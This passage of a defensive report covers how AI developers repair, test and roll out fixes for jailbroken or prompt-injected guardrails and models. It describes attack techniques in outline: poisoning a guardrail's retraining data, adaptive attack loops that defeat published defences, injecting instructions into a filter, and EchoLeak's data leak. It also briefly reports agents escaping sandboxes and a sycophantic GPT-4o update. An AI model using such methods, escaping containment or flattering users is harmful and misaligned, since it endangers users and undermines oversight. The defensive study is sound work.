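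Ming and colleagues report F1 scores for the six threats they describe. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guardrail misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. The original guardrail scored between 22 and 84 on these threats, and the final version scored at least 96 on all six. Its scores on six general safety tests stayed level or rose slightly, so the updates did little harm to its earlier ability.

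The six test sets come mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, and Sangfor decided what counted as harmful. One category is misinformation about territorial sovereignty, on which no off-the-shelf filter scored above 27. A filter from another country may not have been designed to block such claims, so its low score is weak evidence of its quality.

A fairer comparison uses three attacks that Sangfor reproduced from published research and kept out of the training data. The final guardrail scored 94 on classical Chinese, 97 on role-play and 92 on requests disguised as mathematical symbols. But unmodified versions of the free filter Qwen3Guard did about as well on the last two, scoring 98 and 91. The classical Chinese result is better evidence that a round teaches the guardrail the technique itself, because Sangfor's guardrail started at 75 on that attack and no unmodified filter scored above 79.

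Ming and colleagues have published their test sets, so others can repeat these comparisons. Sangfor's customers mostly send single requests, and SESG doesn't yet handle attacks that build up over a longer conversation.

### Keeping attackers out of the updates

SESG could start its rounds automatically, but its makers require a person to confirm each one. They say this keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison.

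Learning from live traffic is dangerous because anyone who can send messages to the guardrail can add to that traffic. Suppose 30 unusual messages were enough to trigger a round of retraining. An attacker could send 30 harmless messages on one subject, made to look suspicious, and the guardrail might learn to block everyone who raises it. A more ambitious attacker would try to get harmful requests into the training data labelled as harmless, so that the next version would let them through. Faster updates would make such an attack take effect sooner.

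SESG's method of writing samples also gives some protection. For a jailbreak technique, the examples supply only the disguise. The labels come from Sangfor's own stock of requests, so an attacker can't change them by sending messages. The protection is weaker for a new harmful subject, because the language models imitate the examples directly. If a reviewer wrongly approves a group of planted messages, SESG will generate thousands of training samples from them.

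Human confirmation is a sensible precaution, but Ming and colleagues give it as a reason for their design and don't test it. A reviewer with two hours and 30 examples would probably catch a crude attempt, but it is unknown how often a careful attempt would succeed.

GuardrailAgent collects jailbreak datasets from the web without human review and uses their popularity as a sign of quality. An attacker could publish a dataset that presents harmless prompts as jailbreaks, inflate its popularity and wait for the system to collect it. Popularity also proved a poor guide to the security of agent connectors.

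Automatic triggers can also miss new attacks. Sangfor compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that retrains itself when a detector flags a prompt as unusual. The detector never flagged two new kinds of misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them. Avoiding both problems is well worth two hours of staff time per round.

### A small add-on for the model

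Improving a guardrail does not make the model behind it less vulnerable. The provider could send a retrained version to deployers who run their own copies of the model, but the file for even a small model is about 13 gigabytes. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a file of less than five megabytes instead.

The file contains a learned prefix, which is 50 lists of numbers that the system places in front of the user's input. A language model converts each token (a piece of text) it receives into a list of this kind. The prefix works like an instruction at the start of the prompt, but its lists don't have to correspond to real words, so training can adjust them freely. The model's own weights stay the same. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and an operator can undo the repair by removing the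 prefix.

Training needs a second, safer model to imitate. The goal is to find the prefix P that brings the deployed model's behaviour as close as possible to the safer model's:

P* = argmin over P of the average, over prompts x, of KL( π_safe(· | x) ‖ π(· | P, x) )

Here π_safe(· | x) is the safer model's probability distribution over the next token after the prompt x, and π(· | P, x) is the deployed model's distribution when the prefix P is placed before x. The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is zero when they match.

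Calculating this directly requires the safer model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate it in two stages that need only the safer model's written answers. First they train the prefix to reproduce those answers. Then they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the original, to make the safe one more likely. Used alone, the first stage produced fluent but still toxic text, and the second reduced toxicity but made the writing worse.

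Training the prefix took about 1.7 hours of processor time, compared with an estimated 96 hours for the safer model it imitated. In one test, the researchers gave Llama 2 prompts that tend to provoke toxic language and collected 25 answers to each. The prefix reduced the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic answer from 99% to 12.5%. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell less, from 98% to 46%.

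The results on harmful requests look even better. Three models that had answered about 70% of them answered none with the prefix, and three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked stopped working. These figures need independent confirmation. For all three models, the table for harmful requests gives the patched model and the safer model the same fluency score to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely if they were measured separately. The jailbreak test was also mild, since the attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal had only five tries.

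A more basic problem is that a second repair can weaken the first. In a further test, a prefix trained against toxic language cut the share of prompts with a toxic answer from 100% to 43%. When the researchers also trained the same prefix against gender bias, the share rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first round. After a third round, on refusing harmful requests, it reached 85%. Averaging two separately trained prefixes brought it back to 100%. A provider that issued a new prefix every month could therefore lose most of the benefit of the earlier ones, whereas software patches usually accumulate.

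Some models also lose general ability. Aya 23, a multilingual model, fell from 49% to 44% on a broad test of knowledge, though the two Llama models barely changed.

The need for a safer model is probably the main obstacle to using the prefix against a new attack. Arif and colleagues worked on broad faults, such as toxicity and bias, in older open models, and for these faults safer models already existed or were easy to train. There may be no model that resists a new jailbreak on the day it appears. Somebody would then have to make the repair in one model before developers could use the prefix to spread it easily to others.

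### Retraining the model itself

Changing the model's weights is the most fundamental repair, but it can be quick if the aim is to restore lost behaviour. Many deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. This can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained Llama 2 to write database queries and found that it then complied with 15% of harmful requests, up from none.

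Researchers repaired corrupted models by training them on a single example, in which someone asks how to bypass system security checks and the model politely refuses. Ten passes over this example took one or two minutes of processor time. The table shows three models that the researchers had first corrupted with 100 harmful examples.

| Attack success rate | Original model | After harmful fine-tuning | After the repair |
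|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples. The models stayed good at the tasks a deployer would have fine-tuned them for. More examples added little safety and made the models worse at those tasks.

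Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by looking at the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. Although a model has billions of weights, about 20 directions in each layer account for 86% to 95% of the push from refusals in the four models they measured. Refusals of very different requests mostly share these directions, so training on one general refusal has nearly the same effect as training on a whole collection. The main directions are also almost opposite to those in which harmful training pushes the weights.

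If the relevant part of the problem really has few dimensions, the size of the model should hardly affect how long the repair takes. Under that assumption and a standard condition on how the training error falls, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of training steps t grows no faster than

r · (ℓ/μ) · log[(L₀ − L*)/ε]

where r is the effective number of dimensions, ℓ and μ describe the shape of the error surface, L₀ is the error at the start, L* is the lowest possible error, and ε is how close to it the training has to come. The total number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, and heavier damage enters only through a logarithm. Their experiments agree with this. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes, and so did models corrupted with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

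The method restores the refusals a model already had, so it is much less useful against attacks that also worked on the original model. Mistral complied with nearly a quarter of the harmful requests before anyone tampered with it, and still with about a sixth after the repair. The tests of usefulness covered database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, so they would not show whether a repaired model had begun to refuse harmless questions about security. The step requires almost no extra resources, so a deployer that fine-tunes its own model can still add it after each round of training and then measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

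Teaching a large model to resist something new takes more data and more time. Arif and colleagues say that making a 7-billion-weight model less toxic takes about 25,000 pairs of answers and a day of training, and that providers typically issue major versions only once or twice a year. Providers can also train against particular attacks between those versions, as OpenAI did with the agent in its Atlas browser.

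A provider that puts separate classifiers in front of its model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, can update the classifiers quickly without changing the model. This avoids the risk that a new version of the model will be more vulnerable to some attacks than the old one, as Fable 5.1 seems to be to persuasion.

### Whether updates only chase known attacks

Apart from those that restore or copy another model's refusals, all of these repairs begin with an attack that somebody has already seen. The first victims therefore get no protection, and an attacker who knows how the updates work can look for whatever they miss. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage, and that attackers may learn to exploit the method a defender uses.

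Updating can still prevent much of the harm from an attack that many people copy. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds ten times an hour (an invented figure). It would succeed 400 to 900 times during the 40 to 90 hours of Sangfor's manual process, and 160 to 240 times during SESG's 16 to 24 hours.

The saving is smaller relative to the total when the time before discovery is included. If nobody notices the jailbreak for a week, it will have succeeded 1,680 times before either process begins. The totals are 2,080 to 2,580 with manual updates and 1,840 to 1,920 with SESG. A company in this position would gain more by noticing attacks a few days sooner than by retraining its guardrail even faster. Bug bounties can help with this if the people who report jailbreaks tend to find the same ones as the people who abuse them.

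Using variants addresses another part of the objection, because a guardrail trained on 1,000 versions of an attack blocks many prompts that nobody has sent yet. The 15-fold reduction on altered attacks shows that this works beyond the exact technique, so an attacker is much less likely to get through just by changing a few words.

An update that lowers the success rate of attacks is much better at stopping the many people who try a published jailbreak once or twice than at stopping one person who can make hundreds of attempts.

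How much an update helps depends on whether the attacker needs the attack to work more than once. Someone who uses a jailbroken model to write scam messages needs the jailbreak to keep working, so each update disrupts the scam. But an attacker who wants one dangerous set of instructions, or one confidential file from a law firm's mailbox, only has to succeed once, and later updates can't take back what was obtained.

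## Testing a fix in isolation before release

An update can stop the attack it was built for but also block harmless mail or let an older jailbreak work again. A team can catch many such problems before release by running the updated system in a sandbox, away from real mailboxes, files and accounts.

Suppose a stranger's email caused a law firm's AI assistant to forward him a client's file, and the developer has retrained the guardrail to recognise such emails. The developer has to check whether the new guardrail stops the attack, whether an attacker can get around it, and what else it changes. A patched connector or a new model version needs the same checks.

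### Building the sandbox

The developer copies everything involved in the attack, including the model version, system prompt, guardrail, search index, stored memory and settings. The copy should differ from the live system only in the parts that could do harm.

Dummy tools replace the real ones. The dummy send tool accepts a message and reports success, as the real one would, but only writes the message to a log. If it returned an error, the agent might give up or try another route, and the test would no longer show what happens in real use.

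The test environment uses false credentials and invented client files in place of real ones, and each fake contains a unique string. If one of these strings turns up in an outgoing message, a simple program can record the leak and trace its source. Attackers can encode or reword what they steal, so someone should also read a sample of the logs.

The sandbox has no connection to the outside network. A stand-in web server answers the system's requests and records them, because data can leave by routes nobody thought of as tools. In the EchoLeak attack, the secret leaked when the chat window loaded an image, so testers who watched only the send tool would have concluded that the attack had failed.

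If the model runs on a provider's servers, the developer can't copy it into the test environment and has to leave one connection open to it. The developer should block every other connection with controls outside the machine that runs the agent, because agents can break out of a sandbox, as Copilot did in the ChatMate attack and agents under test at OpenAI did in 2026.

After each run, the team restores the sandbox to the same saved state. Otherwise a note that the assistant stored during one attack could influence the next.

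### Reproducing the attack and replaying it

The team first runs the attack on the old version. If the attack fails there, the sandbox probably differs from the live system in some way that matters, and a failed attack on the new version would not show that the fix works.

One test run isn't enough, because the same email can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose the attack succeeds in 20 of 100 runs on the old version. If the fix did nothing, the attack would have only a 4% chance of failing 14 times in a row on the new version. Fourteen failed attacks in a row are therefore fair evidence that the fix has some effect, but the attack's success rate could still be nearly 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% takes 300 runs without a successful attack, by the 3/n rule used in audits.

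If the attack succeeds once, the team needs about 470 runs in total, with no further successes, to support the same 1% limit. It can't discard the bad batch and start again, because each new batch gives an inadequate fix another chance to pass by luck. If the attack's true success rate against the fix is 1%, the fix has a 5% chance of getting through one batch of 300 without a success, but a 22% chance of getting through at least one if the team allows itself five batches.

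Testing one email three hundred times also reveals little about how the fix handles other emails, so the team needs variants: the same request in different words, in another language, in an attachment, or in each of the product's modes. AWS's first repair of its programming tool Kiro failed because it covered only one mode. The engineers who build the fix shouldn't see all the variants in advance, since a guardrail can learn to block the test examples but still miss other uses of the same technique.

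The team should report a success rate for each attack variant as well as the average. If the team runs each of 30 variants ten times and three of the 300 runs succeed, the average success rate is 1%. But if all three successes came from one variant, that variant works about 30% of the time, and an attacker who finds it will use only that one.

### Attacking the fix itself

Replayed attacks mostly date from before the fix, but a real attacker will study the new defence and look for a way past it. Testers have to do the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference this makes, using attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

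Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program generated several prompts, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the most promising and produced variations of them. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The table shows results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | Above 95% |
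| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

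Against fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attempts, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks either. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people in the contest, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't describe an ordinary criminal's chances, because the researchers had plenty of computing power and their search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending email normally can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will resist a determined attacker.

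Later tests found the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. This is well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reported, but the models and attack methods differed, so the lower figure doesn't show that defences have improved.

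The number of tries a test allows matters as much as the method. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, a model attacked other models over several rounds in 21 scenarios, changing its approach after each response. The success rate in the first round alone was 0–1%, so almost any defence would have passed a test that stopped there.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget.

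*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in programming tasks. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would reach 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The lower figure at a hundred suggests that attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks but failed on others however often the attacker tried. Testers should therefore report success rates for several numbers of attempts and list the tasks where the defence failed.

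Defences outside the model have done better so far, but the evidence for them is thinner. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. It reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This tailored attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard ones. The researchers wrote it by hand from a single template and used a small model as the agent, and they say a stronger, automatically optimised attack remains untested.

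*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer result for a narrower task. An automated attacker launched more than 20,000 attacks to extract secrets from models behind nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it. This kind of check works best when the code knows exactly which secret to look for, and is less useful for information that a model can paraphrase, such as a client's confidential plans. It can also have gaps, as the link filter in EchoLeak did.

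Developers sometimes call a test adaptive when they have written only one attack against their own defence. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes injected passages from documents, and tests it with an attack that adds a passage on the document's own topic to each end. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. This is a much better test than replaying old attacks, but an attacker who can revise the text after each failure might succeed more often.

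For the law firm's guardrail, the tester should be someone who didn't build it but knows exactly how it works. The team should set the testing time and number of queries in advance, for example two days and 5,000 queries, so that nobody stops early after a good result. It should also record every attack method that works, so that it can use the record for the next fix. In the tests on Gemini, attackers did better with a growing database of past strategies.

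Passing even a thorough adaptive test is only limited evidence that a fix works. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The team can trust a pass much more when the fix is a rule in code or a removed permission, because engineers can inspect these directly.

### The regression set

A regression set is a collection of test cases that the team runs on every new version. It should include old attacks, harmless requests and ordinary tasks, because a fix can make the system mishandle any of them.

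False refusals are a common side effect, as Peng and colleagues found with all five of their updating methods. The new guardrail has learned to flag emails that ask the assistant to forward a file, but clients send such emails every day. The harmless test cases should therefore include many that look like the attack, such as a real client asking for a contract or a lawyer discussing a phishing email, because random office mail would not reveal the problem.

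Every attack the team has fixed should stay in the set, even if nobody has used it for a year, because learned repairs can undo one another. When Arif and colleagues trained their prefix against further faults, it lost much of its effect on toxic language.

A new filter can also become a target. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a guardrail model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can inject instructions into it. Testers should write some emails that try to manipulate the filter, for example by claiming that the security team has already approved the message. The risk is greater if the filter also writes an explanation that the main model reads, because injected text may then pass from the filter to the main model.

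Fixes can also widen permissions. For example, a new guardrail that screens attachments may run under an account that can open every mailbox in the firm, when the assistant could open only its own user's mailbox. Comparing permissions before and after the update takes minutes and shows definitively whether they have widened.

A fixed set becomes less useful as engineers tune the system to pass it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one drawn from changed conditions. They also propose a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed between versions t and t+1:

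D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. If D is 3%, the type of outcome changed for three requests in a hundred, and someone should look at those requests. Some changes will be improvements. D doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer, so the team also has to check whether the answers are correct. Abbas and colleagues propose this measure as part of a conceptual framework and haven't tested it on a real system.

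### Negative flips

Average accuracy can rise even when an update breaks cases that used to work. If the old version handles 900 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one handles 920, the update could have fixed 50 cases and broken 30. Each of the 30 is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 3% of all cases, or 3.3% of the 900 that used to work. Researchers use both denominators, so a report has to state which one it used.

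*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in real model updates. It compared five pairs of successive versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. All the models were open and fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows some of the results, with flip rates as a share of the answers the old version got right.

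| Update | Test | Right before | Wrong after | Flip rate | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 951 | 277 | 29.1% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% | +3.1 points |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 559 | 132 | 23.6% | +12.7 points |
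| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 657 | 32 | 4.9% | +35.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Short programs (MBPP) | 296 | 40 | 13.5% | +2.8 points |

An update's overall gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many previously correct answers it makes wrong. Mistral's update raised accuracy by 12.7 points, but nearly a quarter of the mathematics answers that had been right became wrong.

The rates for general knowledge probably overstate the damage. The models had to choose an answer without working through the question, and the old versions were right less than half the time. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, and getting those questions wrong after the update doesn't show a loss of ability. The mathematics results are more worrying because guessing rarely produces the right number.

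Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which cases would flip. A reliable warning sign would let a team check only the risky cases, or send them to the old model. They tested the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how far the two versions disagreed as warning signs. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a flipped case above an unflipped one, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

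Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on general knowledge. For programming and harder mathematics, measures of disagreement between the versions often helped, but the best measure varied from update to update. These scores apply only when the team already knows which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on general knowledge. A team therefore can't replace its regression set with these measures.

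Sending risky requests to the old model helped little. In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to it and caught at most 40% of the flips, but the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Only one trial gave a clear net gain, and that gain came from catching five of 17 flips. Another drawback for a security fix is that the old model still has the flaw.

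If a model's outputs vary between runs, some cases can appear to flip when nothing has changed. If a model gets each of 1,000 cases right nine times in ten, about 90 will be right in one run and wrong in the next run of the same version. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making each model always choose its most probable next word. A team whose product uses random choices can run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. The update is suspect only if it produces well over that number. For important cases, the team should run each one ten or more times on both versions and compare how often each version gets it right.

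### Deciding by thresholds set beforehand

The team should write down the results a fix must achieve before seeing any test results. Otherwise, people who want to release the fix immediately will find reasons to accept results that fall just short. The limits below are invented examples for the law firm's guardrail.

| Measure | What it counts | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, original attack | Successes divided by runs | No success in 300 runs |
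| Attack success rate, variants | Successes for each variant | No more than one in 30 runs |
| Adaptive attack success rate | Share of scenarios broken within the fixed budget | Less than half the old version's rate |
| False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked, divided by all harmless requests | A rise of no more than half a percentage point |
| Negative flip rate | Cases right before and wrong after, divided by cases right before | No more than 1% above the rate for the old version against itself |
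| Permissions | Additions to the old list | None without written approval |

A limit is useful only if the test is large enough to detect when a fix exceeds it. Detecting a rise in false refusals from 1% to 1.5% takes several thousand harmless requests.

SESG, the system that retrains Sangfor's guardrail, applies a simpler rule automatically. It relies on the F1 score, calculated as follows:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

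TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of harmless messages blocked, and FN the number of attacks missed. As Ming and colleagues describe it, SESG releases a new version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the F1 on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new training data. In all other cases it adds a stage of corrective training and tests again.

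The rule held back two versions that needed more work. Corrective training raised the score for recognising requests in classical Chinese from 92.65 to 96.65, and the score for role-play from 93.46 to 98.44.

Very different filters can have the same F1 score of 95. On a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, one filter could reach that score by missing 95 attacks and blocking nothing harmless, and another by catching every attack and blocking 105 harmless messages. A law firm might accept only one of them. Separate limits for attacks missed and harmless messages blocked would distinguish them.

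F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. The version of Sangfor's guardrail trained on gambling requests caught 98.9% of harmful messages on the subject and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 98.6. If only one in a hundred gambling messages in live traffic were harmful, the same guardrail would correctly block about 99 of every 10,000 gambling messages and wrongly block about 149. Its F1 would then be about 57.

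The rule can miss a drop in general safety. The same version's score on OpenAIM, one of six general safety benchmarks, fell from 77.75 to 73.76. The rule doesn't cover this benchmark, because it applies only to the new threat and those from earlier rounds. Even if it did, the drop of about 4 points would be within the 5-point limit. The next version recovered most of the loss, scoring 76.95.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small losses add up. The score on classical Chinese fell in three successive updates, from 96.65 to 95.23, before recovering. This was harmless, but under the rule the score for any one threat could fall by almost 5 points in every round. A fixed minimum score for each threat would prevent this.

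Some failures shouldn't be averaged with other results. Abbas and colleagues recommend setting separate hard limits for severe failures, so that good results elsewhere can't offset them. For the law firm, sending a client's file to a stranger would be such a failure, however many other emails the assistant handled well.

### What a sandbox can't reproduce

Invented mail has fewer forwarded chains, scanned letters and half-finished sentences than real mail, so a guardrail may block far more in service than it did in the test. The assistant may also retrieve the attacker's email every time from a test mailbox of a hundred messages, but seldom from a real one of 50,000. Using copies of real mail would solve part of this, but it would put confidential material in another place from which it can leak.

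A short test also misses harm that develops slowly through memory. An assistant may save a planted instruction today, include it in a summary next week and act on the summary next month. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that blocking an attack doesn't show that its cause is gone. The survey found little research on whether repairs reach the material an agent has derived from a bad memory entry, or whether the harm returns once the agent starts learning again. A team can test this by planting an instruction, letting the assistant work through many simulated days, applying the fix and then continuing for the same number of days.

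Real users behave in ways that testers don't expect. They paste in strangers' text as if it were their own, approve warnings without reading them and find ways around a filter that blocks their work. They also use the system in large numbers, and Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near capacity may cut off part of its input or turn off a safety check to keep up. A sandbox with one simulated user would never show this, so the team should also test the fix under the heaviest load it expects.

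Outside services are also difficult to imitate. A dummy version of the Teams preview service that just returned a picture would not have fetched the attacker's address, so the test would have missed the route EchoLeak used to send data out.

### Testing during an attack

If attackers are already using the flaw, users remain exposed while the fix is being tested. Limiting the harm during testing with a quick mitigation, such as restricting what the assistant can do, is usually better than shortening the test.

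When no mitigation is available, the team has to choose which tests to postpone. It should still reproduce the attack on the old version, replay it with some variants on the new one, run a few hundred harmless requests and compare permissions. If these checks are automated and prepared in advance, they can take less than an hour. They would catch a fix that doesn't work, a filter that blocks nearly everything and an account with too much access. A few hundred requests won't reveal a small rise in false refusals, but the firm can probably tolerate that for a day.

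The adaptive attack, the full regression set and the long memory test can wait until after release. The team should set a date for finishing them and treat the fix as provisional until then.

How much testing a team can postpone depends partly on how easily it can undo the change. An engineer can withdraw a new filter rule in minutes, so a brief test is reasonable. An update that rewrites an AI assistant's memory or rebuilds its document index may be impossible to reverse cleanly, so it needs the full test even during an attack.

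If a single successful attack would be disastrous, even 300 clean runs aren't enough, because the attack could still succeed just under 1% of the time, which would be too often. The firm should then switch off the feature, or remove its access to the confidential files, until it has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

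## Releasing an update, watching it and undoing it

An update that has passed its tests can still fail in service, because real users send requests that nobody thought to test. Teams therefore release updates gradually and keep the old version ready in case they need it. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance for software makers from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's cyber security centre (ACSC), describes the usual order. The maker's own staff use the new version first, then a small group of customers, and then the maker extends it to everyone in steps. AI systems benefit from an earlier step, in which the update handles real requests without affecting anyone.

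### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each real request, but users see only the old version's results. This suits guardrails well, because a team can easily compare two verdicts on the same message. It also helps make up for the limits of sandbox testing, which uses invented mail, by testing the new version on real requests.

Anthropic ran a new set of jailbreak filters this way on its users' traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filters flagged 0.05% of it, while an earlier system had refused 0.38%. On a million requests, that would be 500 refusals instead of 3,800. The two figures come from different periods, so the traffic may have differed. The flag rate doesn't measure missed attacks, so Anthropic relied on more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing to look for those.

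*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a smaller case, a program that checks the output of a live agent system. On its first shadow run, a rule against repetitive text misfired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. In service, this false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. This doesn't show that it would catch a real fault, since there may not have been one during that time. Their offline test had also shown no false alarms, but it contained only four harmless cases.

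Shadow running works less well for an agent's actions. The new version must not actually send mail, so once it chooses a different action from the old version, the team can't see how the task would have continued. Shadow running also means copying confidential requests to a second system, which needs the same protection as the first.

### The arithmetic of a first stage

In a staged rollout, often called a canary release, the team first gives the update to a small share of real traffic, then increases the share as the update proves sound. The chance of seeing a fault at least once in the first stage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attacks, where p is now the share of requests affected and n is the number of requests the stage covers. The table applies this formula to a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 requests on a service that handles a million a day (invented figures).

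| Share of traffic | Requests in a day | Chance that the fault appears | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10% | 100,000 | Above 99.9% | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 100 |

A 1% stage would therefore have to run for three days to give a 95% chance that the fault appears. Someone also has to notice it. If only one case in ten leads to an alert or a complaint, a 95% chance of noticing the fault requires about 300,000 requests, or a month at 1%.

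Small deployers don't have enough traffic to reach such numbers. If a law firm's assistant handles 200 requests a day and 10% of them go to the new version, that version will take more than four years to receive 30,000 requests. The firm can still catch a fault that affects one request in 20, which has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. For rarer faults, the firm depends on tests before release and on suppliers with more traffic.

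Releasing a security fix slowly leaves everyone still on the old version exposed for longer. Suppose an attack succeeds ten times an hour and the fix stops it completely. If the fix covers 1% of traffic for a day, then 10% for a day, then 50% for a day, about 574 attacks succeed over the three days. If each stage lasts an hour instead, about 24 succeed. CISA, FBI and ACSC therefore advise makers to consider a different pace for urgent security fixes than for routine releases.

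The team should also assign the new version by customer account. If the system chooses a version at random for each request, an attacker whose jailbreak fails can resend it until it reaches the old version.

### Monitoring and stop conditions

During each stage, the team compares the new version with the old one over the same hours, since last week's traffic may have been different. Suppose each version handles 10,000 requests, and the new guardrail blocks 150 of them while the old one blocks 100. If the two really blocked at the same rate, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 tries. The extra 50 could be harmless requests or attacks that the old guardrail missed, so someone has to read them.

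The limits the team set for testing can also serve as stop conditions for the rollout. For the law firm's assistant, too many false refusals might pause the rollout, and a single client file sent to a stranger would end it. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC suggest a mechanism that halts a rollout automatically.

Missed attacks are much harder to monitor than false refusals because attackers won't report a jailbreak that works, whereas a lawyer will complain if mail disappears. As one remedy, the team can send harmless copies of known attacks through the live system at every stage and check that the guardrail catches them.

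Another option is to run a second classifier beside the released one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends measuring how often the two disagree on harmless traffic and raising an alert when the disagreement rate stays above that level. The method works only if attackers haven't also tuned their prompts against the second classifier. Changing that classifier regularly might keep attackers from learning to evade it, but nobody has tested this.

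### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can pass through most of these steps and still go wrong, as happened when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The fault was in the model's behaviour, and no attacker was involved. The main source on the incident is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed a shorter first account.

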